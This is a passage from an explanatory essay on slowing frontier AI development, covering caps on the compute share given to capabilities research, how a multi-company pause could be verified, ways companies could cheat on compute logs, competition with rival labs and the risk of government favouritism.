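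Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of compute that goes to making models more capable. Each company would log the chip-hours, purpose, model and data for every job. It would then sort the jobs into capabilities work and other work, and publish the totals. In their example, capabilities research falls from 66 to 20 percent of compute, while customers get 51 percent.

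Cutting the capabilities share of a company's compute from 66 to 20 percent would leave capabilities work with 30 percent of its former compute. If doubling effort makes progress 1.5 times as fast, progress would run at about half its former pace. The effect wouldn't last if the company kept buying chips. If its total compute grew fourfold a year, 20 percent of the new total would equal the old 66 percent within about ten months. A lasting limit would have to tighten each year or cap the amount of compute instead of the share.

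A full pause is more demanding because well-funded companies in several countries would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check the others. The agreement would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it would expect to slow down or stop temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic points out that arms control treaties with comparable checks took decades to build.

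### Cheating, rivals and favouritism

Anthropic itself raises the main practical objection, that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. At Horinger, Epoch AI could see the buildings go up and could tell from the cooling equipment which parts of the site were probably for AI. But satellite images don't show whether a chip is training a successor or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need the companies' own records to find that out.

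Companies may not want to share their logs. METR had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. A regulator bound to secrecy could probably see more than the public did, but it would still depend on honest logs. Dean and Larsen conclude that their basic logging scheme isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, and that extra measures could reduce the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company with a 20 percent limit could secretly use 26 percent.

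Better algorithms also make it easier to hide a training run. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, then in about two and a half years a site with 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity will be able to train a model that would need all of Colossus 2 today. Inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller sites to prevent anyone from secretly training a model with the same abilities.

Anthropic concedes that a pause by one company would mostly change who is in front. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, arguing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Qian asked people in Washington how large that lead would have to be, and none of them had a clear answer. Companies also face commercial pressure not to slow down. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic tells investors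 that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't close the loop by having AI design its successors.

The three-month lag of open-weight models probably makes this danger look greater than it is. Moonshot wouldn't necessarily pull ahead after a three-month American pause, because some of its speed comes from copying American models, which would stop improving during the pause. It would then have to find the next improvements itself, with less compute. But a long pause would give it enough time to find them, and rented American chips would help.

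Chan and colleagues also warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow down every company except one it favoured. The power to pause a competitor's research would be very valuable if AI were designing its successors quickly, because a few months could span several generations. Applying one published rule to everyone would make favouritism harder, but with only five or so companies able to train frontier models, officials could still choose a threshold that applied to only some of them.
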